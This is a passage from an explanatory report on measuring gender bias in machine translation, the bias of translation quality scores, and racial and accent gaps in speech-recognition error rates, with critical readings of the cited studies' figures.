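WinoMT's creators, Stanovsky and colleagues, warned that its artificial sentences might introduce biases and that developers could probably tune a system to do well on them. *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021) criticized the test for covering only occupations, and added verbs and adjectives with gender stereotypes. Stanovsky and colleagues had already found signs that such adjectives affect accuracy. When they added "pretty" before mentions of women and "handsome" before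 mentions of men, Google's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%.

### Getting the gender right by accident

A system that always translates "the housekeeper" as feminine will be correct when the sentence contains "she", even if the pronoun had no influence. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ only in "he" or "she". A system gets credit for a pair only if it gets the gender right in both sentences. A system that always follows stereotypes, or always uses the masculine, could get 50% of the individual sentences right but would score zero on pairs.

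In tests translating English into Italian, TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation, had an ordinary accuracy of 58.6% but an accuracy on pairs of 36.7%. For Llama 2, the general model it was built from, the figures were 48.9% and 13.1%.

The researchers also replaced "he" and "she" with "they" to find each model's default gender. Their follow-up, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), compared more models. The table shows its English-to-Spanish results for Google's Gemma 2 and two translation models built from it.

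| Model | Both sentences of a pair correct | Masculine when the gender is unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 20.4% | 87.4% |
| GemmaX2 | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| TowerPlus | 87.0% | 92.8% |

In Italian, French and German, TowerPlus was the best at following a stated gender but had the strongest masculine default. It would do well when a text says that a doctor is a woman, but would usually translate the doctor as a man when the text doesn't specify a gender.

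Manna and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words. Switching off up to 20 of the heads that responded most to the pronoun disrupted the feminine translations but left the masculine ones largely unaffected. This fits the idea that these models default to the masculine and need a clear signal to override it.

### Comparing Basque translations with the job market

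Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, adapted WinoMT to Basque and corrected sentences that were ungrammatical, illogical or unnatural. The final set has 1,827 sentences, which 15 systems translated into Spanish and French. The systems included Google Translate and two language models that newer ones have since replaced, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

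The Basque sentences did not reveal anyone's gender, so neither a masculine nor a feminine translation was wrong. Murillo and colleagues therefore compared the translations with figures from the Basque public employment service on how many women and men do each job.

All the systems favoured masculine forms, but most tended to use feminine forms more often for jobs with a higher share of women. In Spanish, the correlation between the translations and the employment figures was 0.49 for GPT-5, the highest of the 15 systems, and 0.39 for Google Translate. The correlation can be high even if a system understates the share of women in every job. For example, a system might use the feminine 10% of the time for a job where half the workers are women, and 30% of the time for one where 90% are.

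To measure the size of the bias, the researchers used a score that compares the share of masculine translations with the share of men in the job:

$$\text{masculine bias} = \frac{\text{share of masculine translations}}{\text{share of men in the job}} - 1$$

A score of 0 means the two shares match, and 1 means the masculine appears twice as often as expected. Housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women, scored 23.4 in Spanish, which implies that about 85% of the translations were masculine. (The same calculation gives 104% for cashiers, which is impossible, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly wrong.)

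This score exaggerates the contrast between jobs. It can reach 27.6 for a job where 3.5% of workers are men, but only 1 where half are. The equivalent score for feminine bias cannot exceed 0.18 for a job where 85% of workers are women. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently made feminine, and it scored exactly 0.18 in Spanish. Murillo and colleagues call this bias very weak, but the score could mean that the systems translated nearly every nurse as a woman. Their overall finding is still convincing, because the systems rarely overused the feminine even for jobs dominated by men, where the score could have been high.

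They also tested translation into Basque, using masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences. Most differences in quality were small. The few statistically significant ones favoured the masculine versions when translating from Spanish and the feminine versions when translating from English. These results come from automatic quality scores, which can themselves be gender-biased.

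### When 356 masculine forms became 544

*ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) uses more natural sentences, from a collection made for testing speech translation. A linguist labelled the gender of words referring to people in the English sentences and in Italian translations by TowerInstruct and an older model, mBART.

| Label | English original | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
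| Masculine | 356 | 544 | 570 |
| Feminine | 294 | 210 | 181 |
| Ambiguous | 909 | not used | not used |

It looks as if the systems turned many women into men. Rescigno and colleagues then matched the people in each English sentence to those in the translation, and found that this was rare:

| English to Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Gender kept | 277 | 253 |
| Feminine to masculine | 8 | 25 |
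| Masculine to feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Ambiguous to masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous to feminine | 35 | 29 |

Among the matched cases where the English specified a gender, TowerInstruct was right 97% of the time and mBART 90%. Nearly all the errors affected women. When the English was ambiguous but the Italian specified a gender, both systems chose the masculine in more than 85% of cases.

The study also reports a precision of only 32% for TowerInstruct's masculine forms, but it counts words with no match and guesses about people whose gender is ambiguous as errors. The same translations can therefore look very accurate or very poor, depending on whether a reasonable guess counts as an error.

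Nearly 500 of the English labels had no match in each translation, partly because Italian often omits pronouns, so the comparison has gaps. It also depends on whether the masculine is neutral when Italian speakers use it for people whose gender is unknown, as they traditionally do. This is disputed. Someone who accepts the masculine as neutral could regard most of the 215 masculine guesses as ordinary Italian, but Rescigno and colleagues deliberately do not accept it as neutral.

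### Measuring uncertainty

A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) argue that a model should strongly favour the correct gender when the source text states it, but spread its probability over both genders when the source text is ambiguous.

To test this, they drew 128 translations of each sentence at random from the model and measured how similar they were in meaning. The *surprisal* of a translation $y$ is high if it differs from most of the others:

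$$I(y) = -\log\big(\text{average similarity of } y \text{ to the sampled translations}\big)$$

Averaging the surprisal over all the samples gives the model's uncertainty about the sentence.

The researchers first checked this measure on sentences with a stated gender, using three models and four target languages. Models with higher gender accuracy tended to show lower surprisal for correct translations relative to incorrect ones, with a rank correlation of −0.58. A simpler measure of confidence, which compares the log probabilities of the correct and incorrect translations, did not track gender accuracy. Its value was 0.00 or 0.01 in every case, so it barely distinguished the models. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think the similarity measure works better because it also detects gender in verbs and other words that agree with the noun.

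They then compared sentences with a stated gender to ambiguous ones. The table shows the results for OPUS-MT, a freely available family of translation models.

| Target language | Gender accuracy | Uncertainty, gender stated | Uncertainty, gender ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68% | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| French | 64% | 1.79 | 1.43 |
| Ukrainian | 45% | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Russian | 49% | 1.56 | 1.68 |

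The values in the last column should be higher than those in the column before it, but for Spanish and French they are lower. The models that were better at following a stated gender were therefore worse at remaining uncertain when none was stated.

The Ukrainian and Russian models are not necessarily fairer. The measure responds to any variation in meaning, so their extra uncertainty might not be about gender. Gender accuracy is also harder to interpret in Russian, where some feminine job titles sound rude. Russian speakers may call a woman doctor *vrach*, which is masculine, because the feminine *vrachikha* is disrespectful. A test that expects a feminine noun would count the polite translation as a mistake.

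The Spanish model made the mechanic a woman in 43 of 128 translations of "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair". When "they" replaced "she", it never did. To try to remove bias, the researchers applied a method that weakens the link between occupations and gender inside the model. The number of translations with a female mechanic rose to 55 for the "she" sentence but stayed at zero for the "they" sentence.

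In Ukrainian, the same method made the mechanic a woman in all 128 translations with "she", up from 72. An accuracy test would have shown only this improvement. But the method also made the mechanic a woman in every translation with "they", so it had replaced a masculine default with a feminine one.

### What should a fair translation do?

These tests reward different behaviour because they rest on different aims:

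| Aim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Keep a stated gender | Accuracy on minimal pairs |
| Balance the guesses | Share of feminine forms when the gender is unstated |
| Offer both forms | Share of ambiguous sentences for which users see both |
| Write neutrally | Share of ambiguous sentences translated without gender |

The first aim is the least controversial, but it does not help with ambiguous sentences. For those, a designer who wants balance still has to decide which gender ratio to aim for. Matching the Basque job market would make 96.5% of housekeepers women, which is statistically accurate but reinforces a stereotype. Using each gender half the time would avoid that, as long as the balance holds within each job, because a system that made every doctor a man and every nurse a woman could also reach 50% overall.

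Even if a system uses masculine and feminine forms equally often, each translation is still a guess that may be wrong, and the same doctor could change gender from one paragraph to the next. A system can avoid guessing by offering both forms or using neutral wording. But the usual WinoMT software counts a word with no detectable gender as an error, so a system that used more neutral wording could get a worse score.

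### What translation products offer

Google began offering both feminine and masculine translations in December 2018. Someone who typed the Turkish *o bir doktor* would see both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". The feature covered only single words for translation from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

At first, Google generated the feminine and masculine versions separately. They often differed in more than gender, so the software failed to show them for up to 40% of the queries that should have had them. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes the replacement, which makes one translation and checks whether it has added a gender. If so, a second model rewrites it in the other gender, and a final check confirms that nothing else has changed.

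Google measured how often the system still chose a gender that the source had not specified. For Turkish into English, the new method reduced this by 95% and the old method by 60%, both relative to a system without the feature. When Google showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

An outside test had much worse results. AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* reports that more than two years after the launch, Google gave both French forms for "developer" but only the masculine for "the developer". Even "the developer is a woman" came out masculine. Of 440 test translations, 182 were wrong, mostly because feminine forms had become masculine. The 97% figure is compatible with this because it covers only the cases where Google showed two versions.

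Microsoft's *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023) announced a similar feature for translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian. The feature first checks the sentence for clues about gender. In "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", "her" indicates that the lawyer is a woman, so Bing offers alternatives only for the driver.

In March 2025, the German translation company DeepL launched Clarify, which asks users about ambiguous passages, including which gender the writer means, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). When DeepL's language experts collected examples of useful questions, many were about gender. ITdaily reported that, at launch, the feature was available only to paying users translating between English and German. Asking can resolve the ambiguity if the user knows the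 answer, but someone translating a stranger's text may not.

Google's feature was still limited in June 2026, when its help page described feminine and masculine translations of single words in several languages, but of short phrases and sentences in fewer languages. In February, Google had also added alternative translations generated by its Gemini models, with explanations of when to use each. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) presents these mainly as help with idioms and tone.

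Sometimes the missing information is the speaker's gender. Hindi verbs can show whether "I" is a woman or a man, and translation systems often give women masculine verbs. Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) describes a tool that corrects these verbs in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati without retraining the translation system. Any such tool needs to know the speaker's gender, and asking would be safer than guessing from the voice, which could get some people wrong.

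### The case for and against neutral wording

Neutral wording avoids inventing a gender, and a single neutral translation is enough even for longer texts. With gendered forms, a text about three people of unknown gender has eight possible combinations of feminine and masculine, which is too many to show a user.

Gender fairness can also include people who are neither women nor men, who are left out when the only choices are feminine and masculine. Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) found in *What about “em”?* that commercial translation systems fail to handle neopronouns, which some people use instead of "he" or "she". Most of the tests above have a similar gap, because they treat "they" as a sign that the gender is unknown. When a person has chosen "they" as their pronoun, it does not mean that the gender is unknown, and both *el doctor* and *la doctora* may be wrong.

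Gender-neutral wording sounds more natural in some languages and sentences than in others. An Italian translator can replace *contenta* or *contento* ("happy") with *felice*, which means the same thing and doesn't change with gender. "The doctor" is harder to make neutral in Spanish. *El personal médico* avoids giving the doctor a gender, but it means "the medical staff" rather than one doctor. Some Spanish speakers use new gender-neutral forms ending in *-e*, but many readers would find these unfamiliar or object to them.

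Robertson (2024) argues in *Removing the Binary* that treating the masculine as the norm marginalises other people, and that neutral language could especially help LGBTQ+ people. Robertson concludes that removing gender from a language is possible but would not undo the effect gendered language has already had on how people think.

Neutral wording can also remove information that matters. If an article is about the first woman to lead a hospital, a translation that hides her gender leaves out the main fact. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) therefore introduces a test of whether language models translating from English into German, Greek, Italian and Spanish can write neutrally "only when appropriate". A system would fail the test if it always used neutral wording or never did.

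Translation companies can also let their customers decide on the wording. DeepL's *Ensure consistent tone and style for your brand* advertises rules that a business can set for its translations, including rules on inclusive language. The business can then suit the wording to its readers, but the people described in the text usually have no say in it.

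## Do translation scores show who is served badly?

The gender tests in the previous section check a few words in each sentence. Developers more often judge a translation system by a general quality score, averaged over hundreds or thousands of sentences. A better average does not guarantee better handling of gender. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested systems translating from English into Spanish, OPUS-MT scored 84.9 on a standard quality measure and M2M100 scored 72.1, but M2M100 gave the right gender slightly more often (71% of the time, against 68%).

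### What each score was built to predict

The oldest automatic scores measure overlap with a human translation, called the reference. BLEU counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with the reference, and penalises translations that are too short. A similar score, chrF, compares sequences of characters. Overlap scores can favour a dangerous mistranslation over a correct translation. If the reference is "Do not take this medicine with alcohol", the translation "Do take this medicine with alcohol" shares all six of its words with the reference, while "Never combine this drug with alcohol" shares only three.

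A learned score estimates the rating a person would give a translation. COMET, the best known, is a neural network trained on past human ratings that compares the translation with the original and a reference translation. Quality estimation needs no reference, so it can score any translation. Many developers now ask a large language model for the rating instead. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a model from the company Cohere, reports that established learned scores no longer track human ratings well. Cohere used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the translations.

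*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of human rating. In one, raters mark the errors and then set a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect"). In the other, known as MQM, each minor error lowers the score by one point and each major error by five.

Averaging can hide a serious mistake whichever score is used. Suppose an update raises the scores of 999 sentences by 0.1 points each but ruins another, whose score falls by 60 points. The average rises by about 0.04 points, so the update looks like an improvement even if the ruined sentence was about medicine.

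Individual scores only help if they are accurate, and they are much less reliable than averages. In the 2025 tests, language models were the best at identifying the better of two systems overall, but older scores such as chrF beat them on individual passages. Some quality estimators also gave high scores to translations that began faithfully and then drifted into fluent but irrelevant text.

### Estimators that favour masculine forms

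*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether quality estimators are themselves biased. The study used 11 estimators to score two professional translations of each English sentence about a person. The two translations differed only in the person's gender. The sentences came from established datasets, and the translations covered eight languages.

If the English doesn't reveal a person's gender, the masculine and feminine translations should get the same score. Nearly every estimator scored the masculine version higher in nearly every language. Most also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones.

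When the English did state the gender, the researchers counted an error if the wrong version scored at least as high as the right one. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the eight languages.

| Estimator | Error rate | Error rate for women divided by error rate for men |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 |
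| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 |

When only the preceding sentence revealed the gender, translating that sentence made CometKiwi 22 more accurate overall but less fair. With the sentence left in English, CometKiwi 22 made errors 28% of the time, slightly more often for men. With the sentence translated, its error rate fell to 19%, but it made nearly seven times as many errors for women as for men, a disparity that the overall error rate doesn't show.

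An estimator can also look fair because it barely distinguishes between genders. Mistral 7B, a small language model, came close to equal treatment, but in the test with a preceding sentence it gave both versions the same score 85% of the time.

Later evidence suggests that the problem is general. Lavie and colleagues report a test, GAMBIT+, that covers 33 language combinations with more than 8,500 texts in each. All the scorers that rated its translations gave different scores to masculine and feminine versions, with gaps of less than 4% in some cases and more than 100% in others. Most gave higher scores to the masculine overall, but often gave higher scores to the feminine for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.

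### From a biased score to a biased system

Developers use quality estimation to decide which sentences a new system learns from. Zaranis and colleagues applied a typical cutoff of 0.8 to CometKiwi 23 XXL's scores for English–Italian translations of sentences where either gender was correct. The filter kept 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones. A small difference in average scores can lead to a large difference in how many translations pass a cutoff if many of them score close to it.

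Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate sentences are feminine. At those rates, the filter keeps 189 feminine and 525 masculine sentences, so the feminine share falls from 30% to 26%. A system trained on the filtered sentences has fewer feminine forms in its training data, and if its translations later become training data, the next round of filtering starts from a lower feminine share.

Developers also use estimators to choose between finished translations, as Google did in training TranslateGemma. Zaranis and colleagues tried this with TowerInstruct, using 50 candidates for each sentence of unstated gender. They measured how far masculine forms outnumbered feminine ones, with 0 meaning equality. The figure was 45.7 without an estimator, 46.8 with CometKiwi 22 and 43.5 with CometKiwi 23 XXL. Both estimators raised translation quality. They changed the gender balance little compared with the system's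 existing imbalance, and CometKiwi 23 XXL, the estimator that would discard more feminine training data, slightly improved it. Developers therefore have to test an estimator on the task they will use it for.

### Correcting the estimator

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, propose a correction that leaves the original estimator in place. A language model looks for words in the source that could affect gender in the translation, then writes the missing feminine, masculine or neutral versions. The estimator scores all of them. A second prompt asks the language model for its own score, with instructions to ignore differences that the source does not justify. For a sentence of unstated gender, the final score is

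$$\text{final} = w \times \text{language model's score} + (1-w) \times \text{estimator's score}, \qquad w = \frac{5b}{1+5b}$$

where $b$ is the gap between the estimator's highest and lowest scores for the different versions. The more the estimator reacts to gender, the less the method relies on it.

For example, if an estimator gives 0.84 to the masculine version, 0.80 to the feminine and 0.78 to the neutral, then $b$ is 0.06 and $w$ is 0.23. If the language model gives every version 0.90, the final scores are about 0.85 for the masculine and 0.82 for the feminine. The gap between these two versions shrinks by 23%.

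In tests on six languages, the method raised CometKiwi 22's average ratio of feminine to masculine scores from 0.985 to 0.994, where 1 means equal scores. For English into Hindi, when the gender was stated, it raised the share of correct choices from 55% to 74%. Neutral translations still scored below gendered ones in all three languages tested.

The correction raised a combined measure of the estimator's agreement with human ratings from 0.743 to 0.812 on English–German translations. A language model prompted to find errors directly scored higher (0.830) but favoured masculine forms more than CometKiwi 22 did. Jang and colleagues ran most of these tests on sentences chosen because they involve gender, so it is less clear how reliably the method would find the relevant words in ordinary text.

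### What a wrong gender costs the user

*What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured the extra work that someone translating her own biography may have to do, which is hard to judge from a 0.01 difference in a quality score. In the study, 88 people, mostly professional translators, corrected Google Translate's output from English so that it referred either to women or to men. Different people made the feminine and masculine corrections to the same output, but everyone did some of each, in varying order. Software recorded their time and edits.

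The table shows the professionals' total time for 250 sentences. The last column shows how much lower COMET scored the same kind of output when the reference was feminine.

| Sentences | Into | Feminine | Masculine | Extra time | COMET gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stated | Italian | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 36% | 0.71% |
| Speaker's gender unstated | Italian | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 76% | 2.15% |
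| Gender unstated | Italian | 2 h 38 min | 0 h 57 min | 178% | 4.05% |
| Gender unstated | Spanish | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 81% | 3.34% |
| Gender unstated | German | 2 h 12 min | 0 h 30 min | 334% | 3.44% |

With a group of Italian high-school students included in the average, feminine corrections took a little over twice as long as masculine ones. Savoldi and colleagues also say the feminine corrections needed four times as many edits, but their averages give about three times as many. The students mostly changed only the gendered words, and their feminine corrections took more than four times as long as their masculine ones.

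The size of the disparity depends on whether it is measured in percentages or minutes. German looks almost twice as bad as Italian in percentages, 334% against 178%, because the masculine German versions needed so little work. But the extra time was nearly identical, at 102 minutes for German and 101 for Italian, or about 24 seconds a sentence. Minutes better measure the burden on a user, and the percentage shows how unequally the service treats its users.

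COMET scores showed the correct direction of the gap every time, and the COMET gap was smallest where the extra time was smallest. But the COMET gaps for Spanish and German were almost equal, although the extra correction time was 43 minutes longer for German. For individual sentences, COMET gaps had a correlation of only −0.17 with the gaps in time, and BLEU gaps had one of −0.18 (a perfect predictor would score −1). These correlations are weak partly because people work at different speeds. Even the number of edits had a correlation of just 0.54 with time. Still, these scores can't predict how much longer a particular woman would spend on her text.

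Savoldi and colleagues also estimated who would pay for the extra editing. Under one common scheme, an agency charges according to how much the translator had to change. For the 5,629 words in the Italian tests, the customer would pay €202.63 for the feminine version, 14% more than the €177.30 for the masculine version. Under another scheme, the price depends only on the number of words, so both versions would cost €177.30 and the translator would do the extra work unpaid. The 14% difference depends heavily on the price bands, because the feminine edit rate of 10.92 was just above a threshold of 10.

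The sentences all involved gender, so the difference would be smaller in an average document. Google has changed its models since, so someone would need to repeat the experiment to measure the difference today. Other researchers have begun to measure usefulness directly. *Ouvia* (2026), for example, offers a framework for testing how usable speech translation is in real conversations.

### Comparing languages

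The same product can serve people unequally by language as well as by gender. To compare languages, researchers need the same content in all of them. FLORES+, which Murillo and colleagues adapted for their Basque tests, has 1,012 English sentences from news, children's books and travel guides, with translations into about 200 languages and varieties. Contributors keep extending and correcting it. Dale, Burchell and colleagues accepted seven extensions or revisions of FLORES+ and similar datasets in one year (*Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

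Even with identical content, a score of 85 in one language may not mean the same as 85 in another. *XQ-MEval* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o inserted major errors into good translations in nine languages, and native speakers checked the results. Among translations with one error, COMET's scores typically varied between languages by 2.5% of their average. Among those with five errors, they varied by 7.6%. For a newer version, xCOMET, the figures were 10% and 29%. The scores were therefore least comparable for bad translations, which matter most for finding poorly served users.

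The writing system seems to be one cause of score differences between languages. In *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (Salvin and Hingmire, 2026), human raters found no errors in the Malayalam or Hindi translation of "Hydrogen ions are protons that had their electrons stripped off them," but COMET gave the Malayalam 95.6 and the Hindi 33.0. Across 1,400 sentences per language, Gujarati averaged 14 points more than Hindi. When the researchers rewrote both in the Latin alphabet, the gap shrank to 2.3 points.

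The proposed explanation is that COMET first cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which suits some scripts much better than others. Rewriting all the text in Latin letters does not solve the problem, because COMET's scores then matched human ratings less closely in all five Indian languages tested.

Both studies propose rescaling the scores. *XQ-MEval* sets the scale for each language using translations with known numbers of errors, so a language with worse translations can still score lower. Salvin and Hingmire give each language's scores the same overall distribution, which improved agreement with human ratings from 0.300 to 0.399 when they pooled the languages. But if Hindi users got worse translations on average, this method would hide it.

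### Where the evidence is thinnest

Automatic scores are especially weak for many of the languages where users most need a warning about bad translations. Lavie and colleagues describe a test with 12,768 human ratings of translations in 11 language pairs from sub-Saharan Africa. Most scorers' results had a correlation below 0.4 with the human ratings. For Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlation was around 0.1, so the scores contained almost no information about quality. chrF, an older scorer, did about as well as the strongest modern one.

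This makes claims of success across many languages hard to interpret. *North Small Translate* describes WMT24++, which covers 55 languages and dialects, as mostly "solved" by the best systems, but adds that the 2026 competition's test is much harder. High scores on WMT24++ also don't show how well systems translate the thousands of languages it leaves out, or the dialects of a language it tests only in standard form. The 2025 competition tested Egyptian Arabic specifically, along with Bhojpuri and Maasai. Those results are better evidence of how well systems serve speakers of these varieties than a score for "Arabic" or a worldwide average.

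Smaller models, which are cheaper to run, have particular trouble, as research in the *Proceedings for the Ninth Workshop on Technologies for Machine Translation* (2026) documents on 200 languages. The same research reports that after training on the output of stronger models, models with 2 to 3 billion parameters could often match ones with up to 70 billion. Poor service in a small language therefore partly results from where developers direct their effort.

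### Translation in a hospital

In medicine, a wrong score for a single sentence could harm a patient. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), which Jang and colleagues cite, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues asked physicians to decide whether machine translations of emergency department discharge instructions were safe to give to patients. Quality estimation helped the physicians judge when to rely on a translation, but translating the text back into English was better at exposing critical errors.

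A translation can get a high quality score even when it drops the word "not" from an instruction. Back-translation would probably reveal that to a doctor who can't read the patient's language, but the second translation can introduce an error or hide one from the first. Both aids also depend on software that works in the patient's language. A hospital treating an Emakhuwa speaker would have little reason to trust the score and would need someone who speaks the language to check the instructions.

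## How large are the gaps between speakers in speech recognition, and what causes them?

Speech recognition is easier to score than translation, because a recording usually has only one correct transcript. Researchers have repeatedly found that speech recognition systems make more errors for Black Americans than for white Americans, and more for many regional and foreign accents than for mainstream American English. They agree less on the size and causes of these gaps, partly because they compare errors in different ways.

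### Counting wrong words

The standard score is the *word error rate*:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the recogniser replaced, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words the person said. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser writes "turn of the chicken light", two of the five words are wrong, so the error rate is 40%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds long passages that nobody said. The formula counts every error equally, however much it affects the speaker.

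Researchers have to standardise the recogniser's transcript and the human transcript before comparing them. Otherwise a recogniser that wrote "going to" would be marked wrong whenever the human transcriber had typed "gonna".

### Five commercial systems in 2020

The best-known test is by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 2,141 clips from each group, matched by speaker age, gender and clip length. They also found 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that both Black and white speakers had said.

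| System | All clips: Black speakers | All clips: white speakers | Identical phrases: Black speakers | Identical phrases: white speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 45% | 23% | 28% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 15% | 13% | 7% |
| Average of all five | 35% | 19% | 19% | 10% |

On identical phrases, the ratio of error rates stayed at about two, but the difference fell from 16 percentage points to 10. Koenecke and colleagues call this gap "equally large", which is true only of the ratio.

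Some of the transcripts were useless, which the average error rates don't show. The systems got more than half the words wrong in 23% of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers. Black men had the highest average error rate, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women.

The two sets of recordings differed in more than the speakers' race. The white speakers lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States. The interviews from Princeville, North Carolina, which had the highest error rates, were recorded on cassette tape in 2004. Tape can't explain the whole gap, because the median error rate was 31% for digital recordings of Black speakers in Washington, DC, compared with 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites.

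Black speakers in Rochester, New York, had a median error rate of only 20%. They also used the fewest features of African American English, a variety with its own consistent rules of pronunciation and grammar. A linguist counted about 5 such features per 100 words in Rochester and 19 in Princeville. This suggests that error rates depended on how people spoke, and that a racial average combines people with very different error rates.

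### Newer systems and other accents

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided the problem of regional differences by comparing only people from the Pacific Northwest. Each person read a list of words, each in the sentence "write ___ today".

| System | White | African American | Yakama (Native American) | ChicanX (Mexican American) |
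|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |

The gap in error rate between Black and white speakers ranges from zero on IBM's system to 10 points on Apple's and Google's. Scott and colleagues write that white speakers had the lowest error rate on every system, but their IBM figures show a tie. With only four speakers in each group, one unusual voice could change a result a lot.

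Scott and colleagues ran the commercial systems in 2022, using undated recordings from a collection they cite as 2007. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to current products.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine publicly downloadable models on Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset in which Americans of seven ethnic groups read the same sentences aloud. All nine had their highest error rate for Black speakers. The table shows five of the models.

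| Model | White | Black | Best-served group | Highest rate ÷ lowest | Black ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 3.3% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Granite 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 5.3% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen | 4.9% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether gaps close as the technology improves by running 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it grew again with each of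 the latest releases.

With 16 systems, only a fairly strong trend would reach statistical significance, so a slow improvement could have been missed. But the results are inconsistent with the idea that each new generation reliably narrows the gap.

### A ratio or a difference?

Suppose that two recognisers have the following error rates for groups A and B:

| | Recogniser 1 | Recogniser 2 |
|---|---|---|
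| Error rates for A and B | 2% and 4% | 26% and 42% |
| Ratio of the error rates | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Difference | 2 points | 16 points |
| B's correct words as a share of A's | 98% | 78% |

Recogniser 2 looks fairer than Recogniser 1 by the ratio of the groups' error rates, but much less fair by the difference between them. The ratio also depends on whether we count wrong words or correct ones, as the last row shows. Someone in group B who dictated a 100-word message would have about 4 errors to fix with Recogniser 1 and 42 with Recogniser 2, and would surely choose Recogniser 1.

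The figures for recogniser 2 are rounded from those of Wav2Vec2. Wav2Vec2 is the least accurate of the nine models for every ethnic group, yet it has the smallest ratio between the error rates of the worst- and best-served groups. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B has almost twice that ratio but makes about a fifth as many errors for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call the Wav2Vec2 result "low-accuracy parity" and recommend publishing each group's error rate alongside any relative measure.

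The ratio of error rates is still useful because differences in percentage points tend to shrink when recognisers improve for everybody. This can look like progress towards equality even if one group still has twice as many errors as another.

The size of the reported gap depends as much on which groups are compared as on how the gap is calculated, so a critic and a company could accurately quote very different figures for the same system. For Whisper large-v3, the ratio of error rates is 3.1 between the worst- and best-served groups but only 1.1 between Black and white speakers, because white speakers also had nearly three times the error rate of Asian speakers.

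The choice of recordings also affects the measured gap between men and women. On Fair-Speech, the smallest Qwen3 model had an error rate of 8.8% for men and 3.6% for women. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, the same model had a slightly higher error rate for women (11.0%) than for men (10.6%).

### When adjusting the figures hides the harm

If one group's recordings are noisier than another's, a comparison of averages will mix the effect of the noise with the effect of the speech. Researchers can try to separate them with regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to the error rate of clip $i$:

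$$\text{error rate}_i = a + b \times \text{group}_i + c \times \text{noise}_i + d \times \text{content}_i + \text{chance}_i$$

If $\text{group}_i$ is 1 for Black speakers and 0 for white speakers, $b$ is the gap that remains between the two groups when their clips have equal noise and similar content.

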